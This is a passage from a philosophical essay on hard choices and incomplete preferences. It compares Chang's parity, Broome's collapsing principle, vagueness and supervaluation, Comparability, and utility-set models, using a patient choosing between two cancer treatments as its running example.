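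The sorbet example is good evidence that some gaps do not come from ignorance. It is harder to extend to the patient, who cannot sample ten years at 70 percent before she decides. She could also be certain enough to act and still be ignorant, since she might reasonably stop investigating without learning that one treatment was better for her.

Chang's case against incomparability depends on our making hard choices rationally. People sometimes conclude, after much thought, that they have most reason to take one of the options. She argues that Raz's appeal to wanting the pear does not explain this. If the desire was relevant from the start, he has counted it twice, and if it was not, he has changed the question. She also thinks that each relation between options calls for its own response. We should choose the better of two options, and we can pick arbitrarily between equally good ones, but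 between incomparable options we can only "plump" for one, without reason to guide us. She reads Sartre as holding that his student is in this position, because there are no reasons or values before he chooses. But reasons do seem to guide us when we choose between careers or places to live.

Raz can answer that a choice is rational if there is a reason for it and no stronger reason against it. On this view, the student who goes to England to avenge his brother acts for a reason, even if that reason is neither stronger nor weaker than his reason to stay. The disagreement is about whether a rational choice has to rest on a comparison, and anyone who thinks it doesn't will not be persuaded by Chang's second argument.

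Her alternative is parity. The difference in value between two options can have a direction, if it favours one of them, and a size:

| Relation | Does the difference favour an option? | Is its size above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Two options are on a par, for example, when they are very different in kind but similar in overall value. A bowl of sorbet and a slice of pie are on a par, but a thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie. Like the absence of a preference, parity is not transitive. Plain pie and pie with cream are both on a par with sorbet, but not with each other. Incomparable options can show the same pattern, so the small-improvement test cannot be used to distinguish parity from incomparability.

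### Can commitment create a reason?

Most of our reasons are "given" to us by facts outside our will. When the given reasons are on a par, Chang argues, we can create a further reason by committing ourselves to some feature of an option, and this is why parity matters to her. Someone torn between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may thereby give herself most reason to become a philosopher. Another person could commit to the financial security of law. Unlike a promise, a commitment needs no one else to accept it, and the agent can withdraw it a moment later. Commitment is also optional. Chang thinks a person can rationally "drift" into law because it will please her parents.

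This resembles Sartre's advice to invent, but Chang's agent cannot invent whatever she likes. Given reasons come first, so nobody can create a sufficient reason for murder by committing to it. Elson replies that the main difficulty remains. A promise creates a reason by adding a new fact, the promise itself. It is much less clear how an act of will could make an existing fact, such as the excitement of philosophy, count for more.

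One of Chang's arguments for this power to create reasons is that people go on deliberating even after they conclude that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. This seems rational, and it would make sense if they were creating reasons. Elson thinks that the advantages and disadvantages of deliberating explain it better. A prisoner who is certain which of two escape plans is better, but has to wait an hour to carry it out, can sensibly keep deliberating. And a shopper choosing between a riper bunch of bananas and a bigger one should not agonise, although neither may be better. Elson concedes that it would be perverse to deliberate between options known to be exactly equal, and Chang wants to explain why that case is different. But he doubts that complex options are ever exactly equal, so the difference may have little to do with real decisions.

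Elson himself attributes hard choices to imprecise desires. A house-hunter may want both a comfortable place to read and a short commute, but her desires may not settle how many minutes of travel an extra square metre is worth. If desires provide reasons, she can change her reasons by changing her desires, but she can do that only by ordinary means, whose results are unpredictable. For example, someone who reflects on industrial farming to strengthen his desire to avoid animal products may instead become hardened to such farming.

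The patient could complete her preference by committing herself to seeing her grandchildren grow up, or by gradually coming to want it more. Either change might lead her to reject every weight below 0.45 and so form a new preference for treatment A, rather than discover one she already had.

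## Is the gap vagueness in "better"?

One possible explanation of the patient's indecision was that "a good quality of life" has borderline cases. Some philosophers extend this idea to hard comparisons in general. They think the word "better" is itself vague, so there may be no definite answer about which treatment is better for her. If she prefers a treatment only when it is definitely better, she will then have a preference gap.

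Indeterminate preferences can also explain vagueness in "better", rather than result from it. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson describes Katie, who lives in Sweden and is choosing between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Manitoba and a cheaper one to the beaches of Florida. Neither seems better for her, and a difference of five kronor in the price would not change that. Elson suggests that it may be indeterminate which trip is better for Katie because her preferences are indeterminate. If so, the vagueness of "better for Katie" cannot explain why her preferences are indeterminate.

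### Borderline cases and sharpenings

Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and some are borderline. Vague words like "bald" lead to the sorites paradox. Losing one hair never seems enough to make a man bald, but if it never is, he could lose all his hair without becoming bald.

Broome analyses vagueness using supervaluation, which Kit Fine set out in 1975. The theory treats a vague concept as a collection of precise ones, its sharpenings. One sharpening of "large country" might draw the line at 500,000 square kilometres and another at 600,000. France covers roughly 550,000, so "France is large" is true on the first and false on the second. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening and definitely false if it is false on every sharpening. "France is large" is neither, but "France is either large or not large" is definitely true.

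A vague adjective can have a precise comparative. "Tall" is vague, for example, but "taller than" is precise because height is a single quantity. The comparative "balder than", however, is vague. *Vague Comparisons* (Constantinescu 2016) compares Gandhi and Churchill in the late 1920s. Gandhi had short, thinning hair all over his scalp, while Churchill had longer, thicker hair with bare patches. Both were bald, but it is unclear who was balder, because there is no common measure of the number, thickness and distribution of hairs.

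Making the adjective precise does not always make the comparative precise. In another of Constantinescu's examples, intelligence consists only of numerical and verbal ability. Cee scores 97 on the numerical test and 52 on the verbal test, and Dee scores 75 on both. If we stipulate that anyone who scores at least 51 on both tests is intelligent, Cee and Dee are both intelligent, but it is still unclear who is more intelligent. On a weighted average, Cee is ahead if numerical ability's weight is above about 0.51, and the ordinary concept of intelligence does not fix the weight that exactly.

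Elson describes such concepts as having a vague "exchange rate" between their dimensions, and thinks "better" is usually like this. For the patient, each weight on length from 0.35 to 0.55 would be a sharpening of "better". Treatment A is better than B on sharpenings with a weight above 0.444 and worse on those with a weight below it, so neither is definitely better.

Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, uses the same structure to explain conflict. A donor can give a box of goods to an arts charity, where it would do 20 units of good, or to a homelessness charity, where it would do 25 units of a different good. Suppose the correct weight on the arts is indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.6, with the remaining weight on homelessness. If the arts weight is 0.4, the arts charity scores 8 and the homelessness charity 15. If it is 0.6, they score 12 and 10. Adding one unit to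 the arts charity's score in each case does not change which charity is ahead. Williams concludes that choosing between conflicting values is a special case of choosing when it is indeterminate which option is best. If so, conflict is a kind of vagueness rather than a rival to it. But the unsettled weight might instead be a question about what to care about, which no account of the word "better" would answer.

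### Soft and hard incommensurateness

In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, the philosopher John Broome calls two things incommensurate when neither definitely ranks above the other and they are not definitely equal. For example, he compares a reddish orange with a series of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and the orange is definitely redder than those near the purple end. Some colours in between are incommensurate with the orange.

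If the incommensurateness is soft, it consists entirely of vagueness. It is borderline whether a colour in the middle is redder than the orange, or whether the orange is redder than it, or both. If it is hard, there are colours in the middle for which the answer is definite: neither colour is redder, and they are not equally red. But "redder" is vague, so the edges of this hard zone should be blurred. The series would then have five parts:

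| Part of the series | Is the colour redder than the orange? | Is the orange redder than the colour? |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Definitely | Definitely not |
| Upper border | Borderline | Definitely not |
| Hard zone | Definitely not | Definitely not |
| Lower border | Definitely not | Borderline |
| Bottom | Definitely not | Definitely |

Broome argues that betterness has no hard zone. Raz disagrees, and so does Chang, who thinks that some options are on a par. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu 2011) reports that Raz recognised soft zones but thought them less significant, because they result from a vagueness that affects language generally. The small-improvement test does not distinguish hard zones from soft ones.

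### The collapsing principle

Broome's best-known argument against the hard kind dates from the 1990s and relies on what he called the collapsing principle. For any adjective F with a comparative "Fer than":

If X is definitely not Fer than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not Fer than X, then Y is definitely Fer than X.

The orange is definitely not redder than a colour on the upper border. It is borderline whether that colour is redder than the orange, so it is not definite that the colour isn't redder. By the principle, the colour is then definitely redder than the orange, so it belongs at the top of the series and not on the border. The same argument, with the colours' roles reversed, rules out the lower border.

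A hard zone would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, so that one tiny step along the series would take us from a colour that is definitely redder than the orange to one that definitely is not. This is hard to believe of a word like "redder" or "better", so Broome concluded that there is no hard zone. If the principle is true, every incommensurate colour is borderline in both columns of the table.

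Broome defended the principle with an example about Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. Suppose it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. Broome thought that the next suburb should plainly be named after Exe, and that this would not be plain unless Exe was greater. A simpler explanation is that Exe is greater on some sharpenings and Wye is greater on none, which is reason enough to choose Exe even if Exe is not definitely greater.

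### Large countries and bald cavaliers

In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson shows that the principle can lead to a contradiction. Elson prefers to holiday in large countries, but does not otherwise care about size. Russia's being larger than the United States is no reason to prefer it, since both are large. Suppose that Ireland, France and China are equally good destinations apart from their size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline.

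Ireland is definitely not better than France, because it is not large on any sharpening. France is better than Ireland on the sharpenings that count France as large, so it isn't true that France is definitely not better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is therefore definitely better than Ireland. France can be better than Ireland only by being large, so France must be definitely large.

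France is definitely not better than China, because China is large on every sharpening. China is better than France on the sharpenings where France is not large. By the principle, China is then definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large. This contradicts the previous result.

Elson's second version compares sets of men by how many tall men they contain. One set has ten tall men, another has ten plus a borderline case, and a third has eleven. The principle implies that the borderline man is both tall and not tall. We could avoid the contradiction by denying that there are borderline cases, but then the principle would have nothing to apply to, and vagueness could not explain hard comparisons.

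Earlier, Erik Carlson had described two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equal in every respect that clearly matters. Alf has more rhetorical skill, but it is indeterminate whether this makes someone a better philosopher. So Beth is definitely not better than Alf, and it is borderline whether Alf is better than Beth. In Johan Gustafsson's example, two cavaliers differ only in that Art is bald and Bart is borderline bald. If baldness makes someone a worse cavalier, Art is definitely not better than Bart, and it is borderline whether Bart is better than Art. The collapsing principle implies, implausibly, that Alf is definitely better than Beth and that Bart is definitely better than Art.

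Broome replied that Carlson's example assumes the kind of indefiniteness that the principle rules out. This reply does not work against Elson, who assumes only that a country can be borderline large. In his 2022 chapter, Broome accepts Elson's counterexample and concludes that the principle is not always true, though he still finds it attractive and thinks it may hold in common cases. He notes that Elson's example contains no hard incommensurateness, because the only countries that are definitely neither better nor worse than France are equally good. The example therefore refutes a premise of Broome's argument but not its conclusion.

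Constantinescu defends a principle restricted to what he calls genuine comparative vagueness. A comparison is vague in this sense only if it would still be vague after we made the adjective itself precise. The comparison of Cee and Dee meets this condition, but the counterexamples don't, because they stop being vague once we settle whether France is large, whether rhetorical skill counts and whether Bart is bald. The restriction only protects the principle from these examples and gives us no new reason to believe it. It also excludes the case of a patient whose gap exists only because "a good quality of life" is vague, since a precise definition would remove the gap.

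Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, pointed out that a weaker principle would be enough to rule out a hard zone. It requires only that, under the same conditions, Y is definitely either Fer than X or equally F. Elson's example satisfies this, because France is either better than Ireland or equally good on every sharpening. A colour on the upper border of a hard zone does not, because on some sharpenings it is neither redder than the orange nor equally red. Broome sees no independent reason to accept the weaker principle once the original has failed, although Andersson and Herlitz disagree. The weaker principle is unlikely to persuade anyone who believes in hard incommensurateness, since it contradicts what they would say about the border.

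### Do comparisons shade by degrees?

Broome now relies more on how comparisons seem to shade into one another. As we move up the series, each colour is redder than the last, and it also seems closer to being redder than the orange. Vagueness can explain this. Within the upper border, a higher colour is redder than the orange on every sharpening that makes a lower colour redder than the orange, and on some others. But every colour in a hard zone is definitely not redder than the orange, so none is closer to being redder than any other. The shading would stop at one edge of the zone and start again at the other.

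The patient's treatments show the same pattern. Treatment A is better than B at 53 percent of the weights between 0.35 and 0.55. A+, which offers one more year of life than A, is better than B at 75 percent of them. Neither is definitely better than B, but A+ comes closer.

Broome does not regard this as conclusive, because something other than vagueness could produce the gradation. Conflict is an obvious candidate. If a patient knows exactly what she means by "better" but is torn between weights from 0.35 to 0.55, more of her weights will still favour A+ than favour A. The gradation is evidence against a theory on which all gaps are alike, but does not show that the weights are sharpenings of "better".

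Chang objects that options such as careers cannot always be arranged in a series that gets steadily better, because a small improvement may make a new consideration relevant or make the parts of a career fit together less well. Broome also uses gradation to explain what goes wrong when someone makes two hard choices on successive days and ends up worse off, but that argument is more about choice than the source of the gap.

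Elson argues for the vagueness view without relying on the collapsing principle. "Better" usually has several dimensions and no precise exchange rate between them, so we should expect it to be vague. That would explain why neither of Katie's trips is definitely better and why a few kronor don't change that. Anyone who proposes a further relation, or a definite failure of comparison, therefore has to show what it adds. Chang replies that how to weigh the components of a value like justice is an ordinary substantive question, and that rival conceptions of justice are competing answers to it, not just different ways of making the word precise.

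### What remains open after stipulation

Chang objects more directly in the same collection. If it is borderline whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and that settles the matter. But suppose someone cannot decide between a career in investment banking and one in interior design. If she stipulates that banking is better, how the two careers compare is still an open question. Chang calls this a "resolutional remainder". She argues that vagueness cannot explain hard cases because resolving vagueness leaves no such remainder.

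In an earlier version of the argument, from 2002, Jack and Jill sort things into piles. If they disagree about whether to put Herbert, who is borderline bald, in the "bald" pile, they have only made different arbitrary decisions. But if they disagree about whether keeping a particular promise is morally better than making people very happy, Chang thinks the disagreement is real and that tossing a coin would not be an acceptable way to resolve it.

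Constantinescu replies that the difference may come from how much the answer matters. Suppose Jack and Jill's boss plans to kill everyone in the "bald" pile. They should not then toss a coin to decide which pile Herbert goes in, although it is as vague as ever whether he is bald. Constantinescu's other example is Jaffa Cakes, which have features of both cakes and biscuits. The United Kingdom charges value added tax on chocolate-covered biscuits but not on cakes, so in 1991 the tax authorities challenged their classification as cakes. When the question went to court, the answer no longer seemed arbitrary, although it was still just as vague whether Jaffa Cakes were cakes.

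Williams describes a case in which the question remains open although no values conflict. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body, so that it is indeterminate whether Omega, who comes out, is the same person. She can have a holiday now if Omega does hard labour later. If Alpha is Omega, this is a good bargain, but if she is not, she is making someone else do hard labour for her holiday. Deciding by a coin toss would seem callous, and after accepting the deal she could still wonder whether she had done wrong.

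Williams explains why. By accepting, Alpha commits herself to the judgement that she is Omega, but she has no grounds for it, and someone else in her position could just as reasonably judge the opposite. She therefore has to regard her way of deciding as unreliable, which will tempt her to reopen the question. When little is at stake, as with Herbert, nobody cares enough to reopen it.

Chang answers that the remainder is not a feeling and does not depend on the stakes. A teacher may be unable to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. If she stipulates that Timmy's is more beautiful, she has not settled how the paintings compare, even though nothing important depends on the answer. Chang also thinks that if stipulation never settled vagueness about values, such vagueness would be a new phenomenon rather than vagueness as philosophers have understood it.

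The finger paintings are a good reply to the idea that high stakes are the whole explanation, but they do not explain away Alpha's case. We also have reason to expect a remainder when we use a vague word to guide our choices. If we stipulate that "bald" means having fewer than 50,000 hairs, we give the word a new meaning and rarely need to return to the old question. But someone who asks which career is better usually wants to know what to do, and she cannot learn that from a new definition of "better", even if the old one was vague.

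Chang's objection may still help us understand a particular person. Suppose the patient defines a good quality of life as anything above 65 percent, works out that A gives her more good years, and still does not prefer A. Then something besides the vagueness of "good quality of life" was keeping her from preferring A. If she is satisfied with the definition and now prefers A, the vagueness was probably the only obstacle.

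Chang also thinks the two kinds of case feel different. We are about as willing to call Herbert bald as not bald, but in a hard comparison we tend to judge that neither option is better. Constantinescu does not find this contrast in his own experience. When he compares Quine with Wittgenstein, he is drawn to Quine for his rigour and to Wittgenstein for his insight. This disagreement suggests that introspection does not reliably identify the source of a gap.

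### What the rival theories make of a gap

On supervaluation, there is no fact about which treatment is better for the patient. But each way of making "better" precise ranks the two treatments, so it is definitely true that either A is better, B is better, or they are equally good. Some philosophers locate vagueness in the world rather than in language. They hold that there are several fully precise ways the world could be, and that it is indeterminate which is actual. The resulting gap has the same structure.

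Epistemicism is the view that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know, such as the number of hairs that separates the bald from the rest. Edmund Flanigan and John Halstead apply this view to hard comparisons, so that the options have a definite ranking that we cannot know. Vagueness is then an unusual form of ignorance, because no evidence could remove it. Elson notes that it is unclear whether this is still a theory of incommensurateness or a denial that there is any.

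Chang finds it hard to believe that there is an exact salary at which one more dollar would make banking the better career. But an epistemicist already believes that one hair can make the difference between being bald and not, which seems no easier to accept. If epistemicism is true, the patient can reasonably ask how likely each weight is to be the true one. She might then complete her preference by averaging over the weights, as she could when she did not know her own tastes, provided she had a common scale. If supervaluationism is true, there is no hidden true weight to assign probabilities to.

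A third approach, fuzzy preference, treats "better" as a matter of degree, between 0 and 1. The economists Ashley Piggins and Maurice Salles have compared it with supervaluation. For example, the degree to which one treatment is better than another could be the share of the patient's weights that favour it. Under the usual fuzzy rules, an "or" statement has the highest degree among its parts, and an "and" statement has the lowest.

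| Claim | Supervaluation | Fuzzy degree |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Indeterminate | 0.53 |
| B is better than A | Indeterminate | 0.47 |
| A is better, B is better or they are equally good | Definitely true | 0.53 |
| A and B are each better than the other | Definitely false | 0.47 |

The last two rows are a serious problem for the fuzzy approach. The claim that each treatment is better than the other cannot be true, so it should not come out nearly half true. Supervaluation avoids this because it evaluates the whole claim on one sharpening at a time. The fuzzy approach has the advantage of measuring how close a comparison is, since A+ is better than B to degree 0.75. But an exact degree seems too precise for a vague concept, and counting the weights differently would have produced different numbers.

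Degrees of truth also cause trouble for the more general collapsing principle that Constantinescu uses in his reply to Carlson. This principle implies that if "A is better than B" is more true than "B is better than A", then A is better. If every degree of truth is a number, the principle closes almost every gap, because the two degrees are rarely equal. The patient's treatments, at 0.53 and 0.47, would not be a hard case. Someone who accepts both this principle and widespread gaps must therefore deny that degrees of truth can always be compared.

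### Is everything comparable?

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that every comparative expression in natural language obeys a principle they call Comparability: whenever two things are each at least as F as themselves, one of them must be at least as F as the other. The opening condition excludes things that F does not apply to. They argue that we need the principle to explain why certain patterns of inference are valid, that exceptions to it would have absurd consequences, and that the best-known arguments against it are weaker than they seem.

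Some of their arguments start instead from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. This seems obvious, but it is difficult to combine with hard incommensurateness. Suppose B is incomparable with both A+ and A, and the boundary between good and not good falls between A+ and A. If B is good, it is better than A. If B is not good, A+ is better than B. Either way, B is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the supposition.

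*In defense of value incomparability* (Olle Risberg and Erik Carlson, 2024) defends the possibility of incomparable options against the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. One way to resist the principle is to say that when two options have very different merits, one can narrowly meet the standard for being good and the other narrowly miss it without the first being better. But this makes it less clear what the standard measures.

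Comparability rules out both Raz's incomparability and Chang's parity, because on either view neither option is at least as good as the other. It does not rule out soft incommensurateness, because on every sharpening of "better", one of the patient's treatments is at least as good as the other. The principle is then definitely true, even though it is indeterminate which treatment that is. Comparability is also compatible with epistemicism, which attributes the difficulty of a hard comparison to ignorance.

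Comparability seems to apply to desires as well as to value, since "wanted at least as much as" is also a comparative expression. If it does, and the patient wants both treatments, she must want one at least as much as the other, although it may be vague or unknown to her which. Someone who thinks the patient's preferences definitely have a gap must either reject Comparability or deny that preferring an option is the same as wanting it more. Cailloux and Destercke can give the second reply, because they require a preference to last over time and through irrelevant changes in presentation. If the patient wants A slightly more this morning and B slightly more this afternoon, she may have no preference in this sense.

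## Which source does a set of utility functions model?

The patient's weights from 0.35 to 0.55 could be weightings she allows herself, candidates for the one weight that is truly hers, or sharpenings of "better". The unanimity rule gives her the same preferences under all three interpretations.

Theorists describe sets of utility functions in various ways. Leonetti suggests that the decision maker is "unsure about his future tastes/risk attitudes", but also mentions groups of people, and a car buyer who cares about price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. For Karni and Vierø, an agent with incomplete tastes is undecided about the right criterion for evaluating risky prospects. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), an agent has several utility functions "in mind" and reserves judgement when they conflict. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) treats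 an incomplete preference as whatever two selves with complete preferences agree on. The word "selves" suggests conflicting values, but the paper applies the model to agents who lack the evidence to rank their options, which sounds more like ignorance.

*Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* lists several causes, including lack of information and the difficulty of comparing options with many attributes, and then sets them aside. It looks for the complete ranking that leads to choices as close as possible, over all possible menus, to those the incomplete ranking leads to. If each option has two scores on a finite grid, and the agent ranks one option above another only when it scores at least as high on both and higher on one, the closest complete ranking orders options by the sum of their scores. This ranking could be a reasonable estimate for an analyst who lacks data about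 someone's complete preferences. But if the person has no settled way to weigh the two scores, they have no complete preferences to estimate.

### Weightings the agent allows herself

If the patient's values conflict, each function represents a way of weighing them that she finds acceptable. Requiring unanimity makes sense because if she preferred A to B when some of the functions favoured B, she would be going against weightings she still accepts. The set shrinks when she gives up a weighting, for example by committing herself to seeing her grandchildren grow up.

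The case for unanimity is weaker if the functions represent selves or committee members, because a committee can also vote. Suppose three members give length weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The middle member is never outvoted, so a majority vote ranks every pair of treatments as the weight of 0.45 does and leaves no pair unranked. Leonetti proves that a family of sets of functions can represent any preference that satisfies independence, even if it isn't transitive. The agent ranks p at least as high as q when every set contains at least one function that does. Majority voting among three members fits this form, with the three possible pairs of members as the sets. Anyone who describes the functions as selves therefore has to explain why each self has a veto.

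If every member of a committee has written down a weight, the range of those weights has exact endpoints. It is harder to believe that one person finds a weight of 0.55 acceptable and 0.551 unacceptable, unless she has adopted an exact rule.

A set of values also need not include every compromise between them. Suppose Sartre's student could stay with his mother and distribute leaflets for the resistance at night:

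| | As a citizen | As a son | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to England | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Stay and distribute leaflets | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The leaflets come first on the average but second on each of the original evaluations. Levi would say that an open-minded student should allow the average. But the student might think that the leaflets would put his mother in danger without doing much for France, and reject any evaluation that puts them first. His preferences would be the same whether or not he allowed the average. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* assumes that the set is convex, so the set includes all such averages. This is harmless if the set only has to represent preferences, but it could be false as a description of what someone has "in mind".

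### Candidates for one true utility function

If one of the functions is the patient's true utility function, she has reason to prefer C to D when all of them rank C higher. She then knows that C has the higher utility, even though she doesn't know which function is correct.

This also gives her an answer to Lederman, who objects to preferring a coin flip between A and B to treatment D when she prefers neither A nor B to D. She can reply that she would prefer the coin flip if she learnt her weight, whatever it was. A patient whose values conflict has no such fact to learn, so the objection is more serious for her.

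On this reading, unanimity is too cautious. People usually think some candidates are more likely than others, and a set of utility functions leaves this out. If the patient who put the probability of the higher weight between 0.2 and 0.6 can use the scoring rule as a common scale, her gap with B at 70 percent runs only from about 19.5 to 21.3 years, instead of from 18.3 to 22.4. She gets the full gap only if she allows every probability from 0 to 1, or has no common scale on which to average the candidates.

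A patient who allows every probability would also face belief inertia. The set could shrink only if evidence ruled out a candidate completely, and evidence about how people feel rarely does that.

*Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay on uncertain beliefs, defends agents who do not settle on exact probabilities. When considerations conflict, our information may give us no reason to weigh them one way rather than another. The essay distinguishes this from distrusting exact numbers or expecting to change one's mind, because it involves suspending judgement. The patient could be in this position when she tries to predict how she will feel in ten years. But that would usually justify a range like 0.2 to 0.6, not one from 0 to 1.

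Evidence does not usually settle exactly which weights belong in the set either. Weights closer to the ends of the range are less likely, and how many of them the patient considers depends on how much confidence she demands. Hill therefore uses nested sets of probabilities, though he assumes that the agent is fully confident of her utilities. He also applies the idea to groups. If two leading experts on an urn agree that half its balls are black, but the wider community disagrees, a group might accept a small bet on the two experts' word but want broader agreement before a large one. A patient could treat her candidate weights in the same way, ignoring the unlikely ones when she chooses a painkiller but not when she chooses between A and B. No single set would then represent all her preferences.

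### Sharpenings of "better"

On the vagueness reading, unanimity comes from supervaluation, provided that the patient prefers a treatment only if it is definitely better. Someone else might prefer whatever is better on most sharpenings. The set of utility functions shrinks if the patient adopts a more precise meaning of "better", but no discovery about her health or her feelings would shrink it.

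The set's sharp edge is a bigger problem for the vagueness reading than for the others. If 0.35 is an acceptable sharpening, 0.349 seems acceptable too, and so on, which is the sorites paradox again. It is vague which cases are borderline, and philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. But if the set stops at exactly 0.35, about 22.43 years at 70 percent is definitely better than B, and one day less is not. Broome rejected hard incommensurateness because he could not believe that "better" had such sharp boundaries, so a defender of vagueness should be unhappy to find them here.

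One way to soften the edge is to replace all-or-nothing preferences with degrees. In the model of Minardi and Savochkin, in *Preferences With Grades of Indecisiveness*, the agent reports a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how inclined she is to prefer one option to another. They represent this number by measuring the set of beliefs that rank the first option higher. If we do the same with the patient's weights and spread them evenly from 0.35 to 0.55, we get the following:

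| Years at 70% | Share of weights that favour it over B |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.53 |
| 21 | 0.75 |
| 22 | 0.93 |
| 23 | 1 |

Her inclination now grows gradually as the treatment improves, but the share still reaches 1 at an exact point, about 22.43 years. A measure that put less and less weight towards the ends of the range would smooth the approach to that point but would not remove it.

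### Why preferences do not reveal the members

An example in *Optimal Consumption--Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* shows how little the set tells us about its source. Imagine two investors. One has two opposed values, a high expected return and a low variance (a measure of how widely the return can vary), and no way to trade one for the other. The other has a definite attitude to risk but does not know what it is. He values a portfolio at

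expected return − (p/2) × variance,

where p is his degree of risk aversion and could be any positive number.

These investors have the same preferences. If a portfolio has at least as high an expected return as another and no more variance, it is at least as good at every p. If its expected return is lower, it is worse when p is close enough to zero, and if its variance is higher, it is worse when p is large enough. For example, a portfolio with an expected return of 8 and a variance of 6 is worth 8 − 3p, and one with an expected return of 6 and a variance of 2 is worth 6 − p, so the first is better only if p is below 1. Both investors have a gap in their preferences, one because he has two values and the other because p might be any of infinitely many numbers.

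Adding mixtures of the utility functions in a set to that set doesn't change the preferences it represents. A patient torn between weights of exactly 0.35 and 0.55 therefore has the same preferences as one who knows only that her weight is somewhere between those two values.

Her preferences do determine the two ends of the interval, but the function at each end gives weight to both length and quality, so neither represents just one of her values. Only a patient who accepts every weight from 0 to 1 has a function for length alone at one end and quality alone at the other. We can't conclude from an ordinary gap that a self who values long life is in conflict with a self who values good health, or that an artificial agent with such gaps contains subagents.

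Aryal (2025) takes this idea further in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, building an ordered structure out of the trade-offs in an agent's preferences. The paper shows that the admissible utility functions are exactly the dual cone of this structure, which is roughly the set of all functions that never count a favourable trade-off as a loss. The preferences therefore determine the whole set, so it cannot add information about what produced them.

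### What further evidence would help

Degrees of inclination would tell us more about the functions than the patient's preferences between treatments can. If she is torn between two fixed weightings with equal influence, her inclination towards A over B is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 when A improves to A+, because one weighting still favours A+ and the other still favours B. If her weights are spread evenly over the interval, her inclination rises from 0.53 to 0.75. So if her inclination grows with each extra year, she probably isn't torn between just two weightings. But we would not know whether 0.75 measured how confident she was that A+ was better or how close A+ came to being definitely better.

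We could also ask the patient to rank menus. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* uses an agent's rankings of menus to represent her uncertainty about her later preferences. Suppose the patient expects to learn her weight before she has to decide. At every weight, keeping both treatments available is at least as good as committing to A, and at some weights it is better, so by unanimity she prefers to keep both. A patient who expects to remain torn between her values has no such reason to keep both available.

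But unanimity does not require her to give up any of her life for the opportunity. If waiting shortened her life by one day, she would have a gap between waiting and taking A now, because at a weight of 0.55 she would lose the day and gain nothing. The patient who gave each weight a probability of one half was willing to give up about eleven months to learn which weight was hers. Willingness to give up time for this information is therefore evidence that a patient regards the weights as candidates for her own and has some idea how likely each is. Unwillingness is weaker evidence of conflict, because she might be ignorant of her weight and expect to remain so.

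### One utility function with a margin of vagueness

An alternative is to give the agent only one utility function and describe her indecision separately. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, do this with a utility function u and a "vagueness function" σ:

a ≻ b exactly when u(a) > u(b) + σ(a, b).

The agent prefers a to b only if a's utility exceeds b's by enough to overcome her vagueness about the pair. Manzini and Mariotti use "vagueness" to mean a cognitive difficulty in comparing options, so it need not involve borderline cases.

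Their main axiom concerns keeping options open. Here a ⊕ b means leaving both a and b available. If the agent prefers a to b and c to d, she must prefer a ⊕ c to b ⊕ d, because however she would choose between b and d, she could do better with a or c. This rules out cycles. If she preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, then by the axiom she would prefer a ⊕ b to b ⊕ c. Combining this with her preference for c over a, she would prefer a ⊕ b ⊕ c to b ⊕ c ⊕ a. But these are the same three options, so she would prefer something to itself, which is impossible.

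If the agent's preferences contain no cycles and the options can be listed one after another, some function u gives a higher number to the preferred option in every pair she ranks. The vagueness function σ then blocks the comparisons that u makes but she does not. If there are finitely many options, σ needs only two values, 0 for pairs she can rank and 1 for all others. Manzini and Mariotti suggest that in this case she is either "confused" or "not confused".

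We can represent the patient in this way by using her scores at a weight of 0.45 as u. The margin of vagueness cannot be fixed. It has to be larger for treatments that differ in kind, because she prefers A+ to A, which scores 0.0225 lower, but does not prefer A+ to B, which scores 0.025 lower. Her scores at a weight of 0.40 would work just as well as u, but they put B above A instead of A above B. So u is no better evidence of a hidden true ranking than Aumann's one-way utility function is. The formula also fails to distinguish gaps from indifference, since σ shows only that she prefers neither option.

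Manzini and Mariotti's other theorem makes the vagueness depend on a single option, so that a ≻ b exactly when u(a) > u(b) + σ(b). It adds two axioms, first that making a dominated option available does not matter, and second that the agent lacks a preference between two options exactly when she would rather keep both open than take either. They think the second axiom is compelling if we infer preferences from choices, because someone who postpones a choice has shown that she cannot make it. It is less compelling for preferences that people report from introspection. In their example, a man taking a woman on a first date is torn between a cheap bar and an expensive restaurant, but would rather settle on either in advance than worry about it during the film.

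In this version, each option b has an interval of utilities from u(b) to u(b) + σ(b), and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its whole interval is higher. The patient does not fit this pattern. Let B+ be B with quality of life at 91 percent. She prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has gaps between A+ and B and between B+ and A. Since A+ is not wholly above B, it starts no higher than B ends. B+ is wholly above B, so A+ starts lower than B+. The same reasoning applied to B+ and A implies that B+ starts lower than A+, which is a contradiction.

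A set of utility functions allows both gaps because it records how the values of different options vary together. A scores between 0.805 and 0.865 and A+ between 0.823 and 0.893. These intervals overlap, but A+ scores higher at every weight. Separate intervals better suit someone who judges each option on its own with some margin of error, like a person guessing how heavy two parcels are by lifting them. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) extends the interval approach to lotteries.

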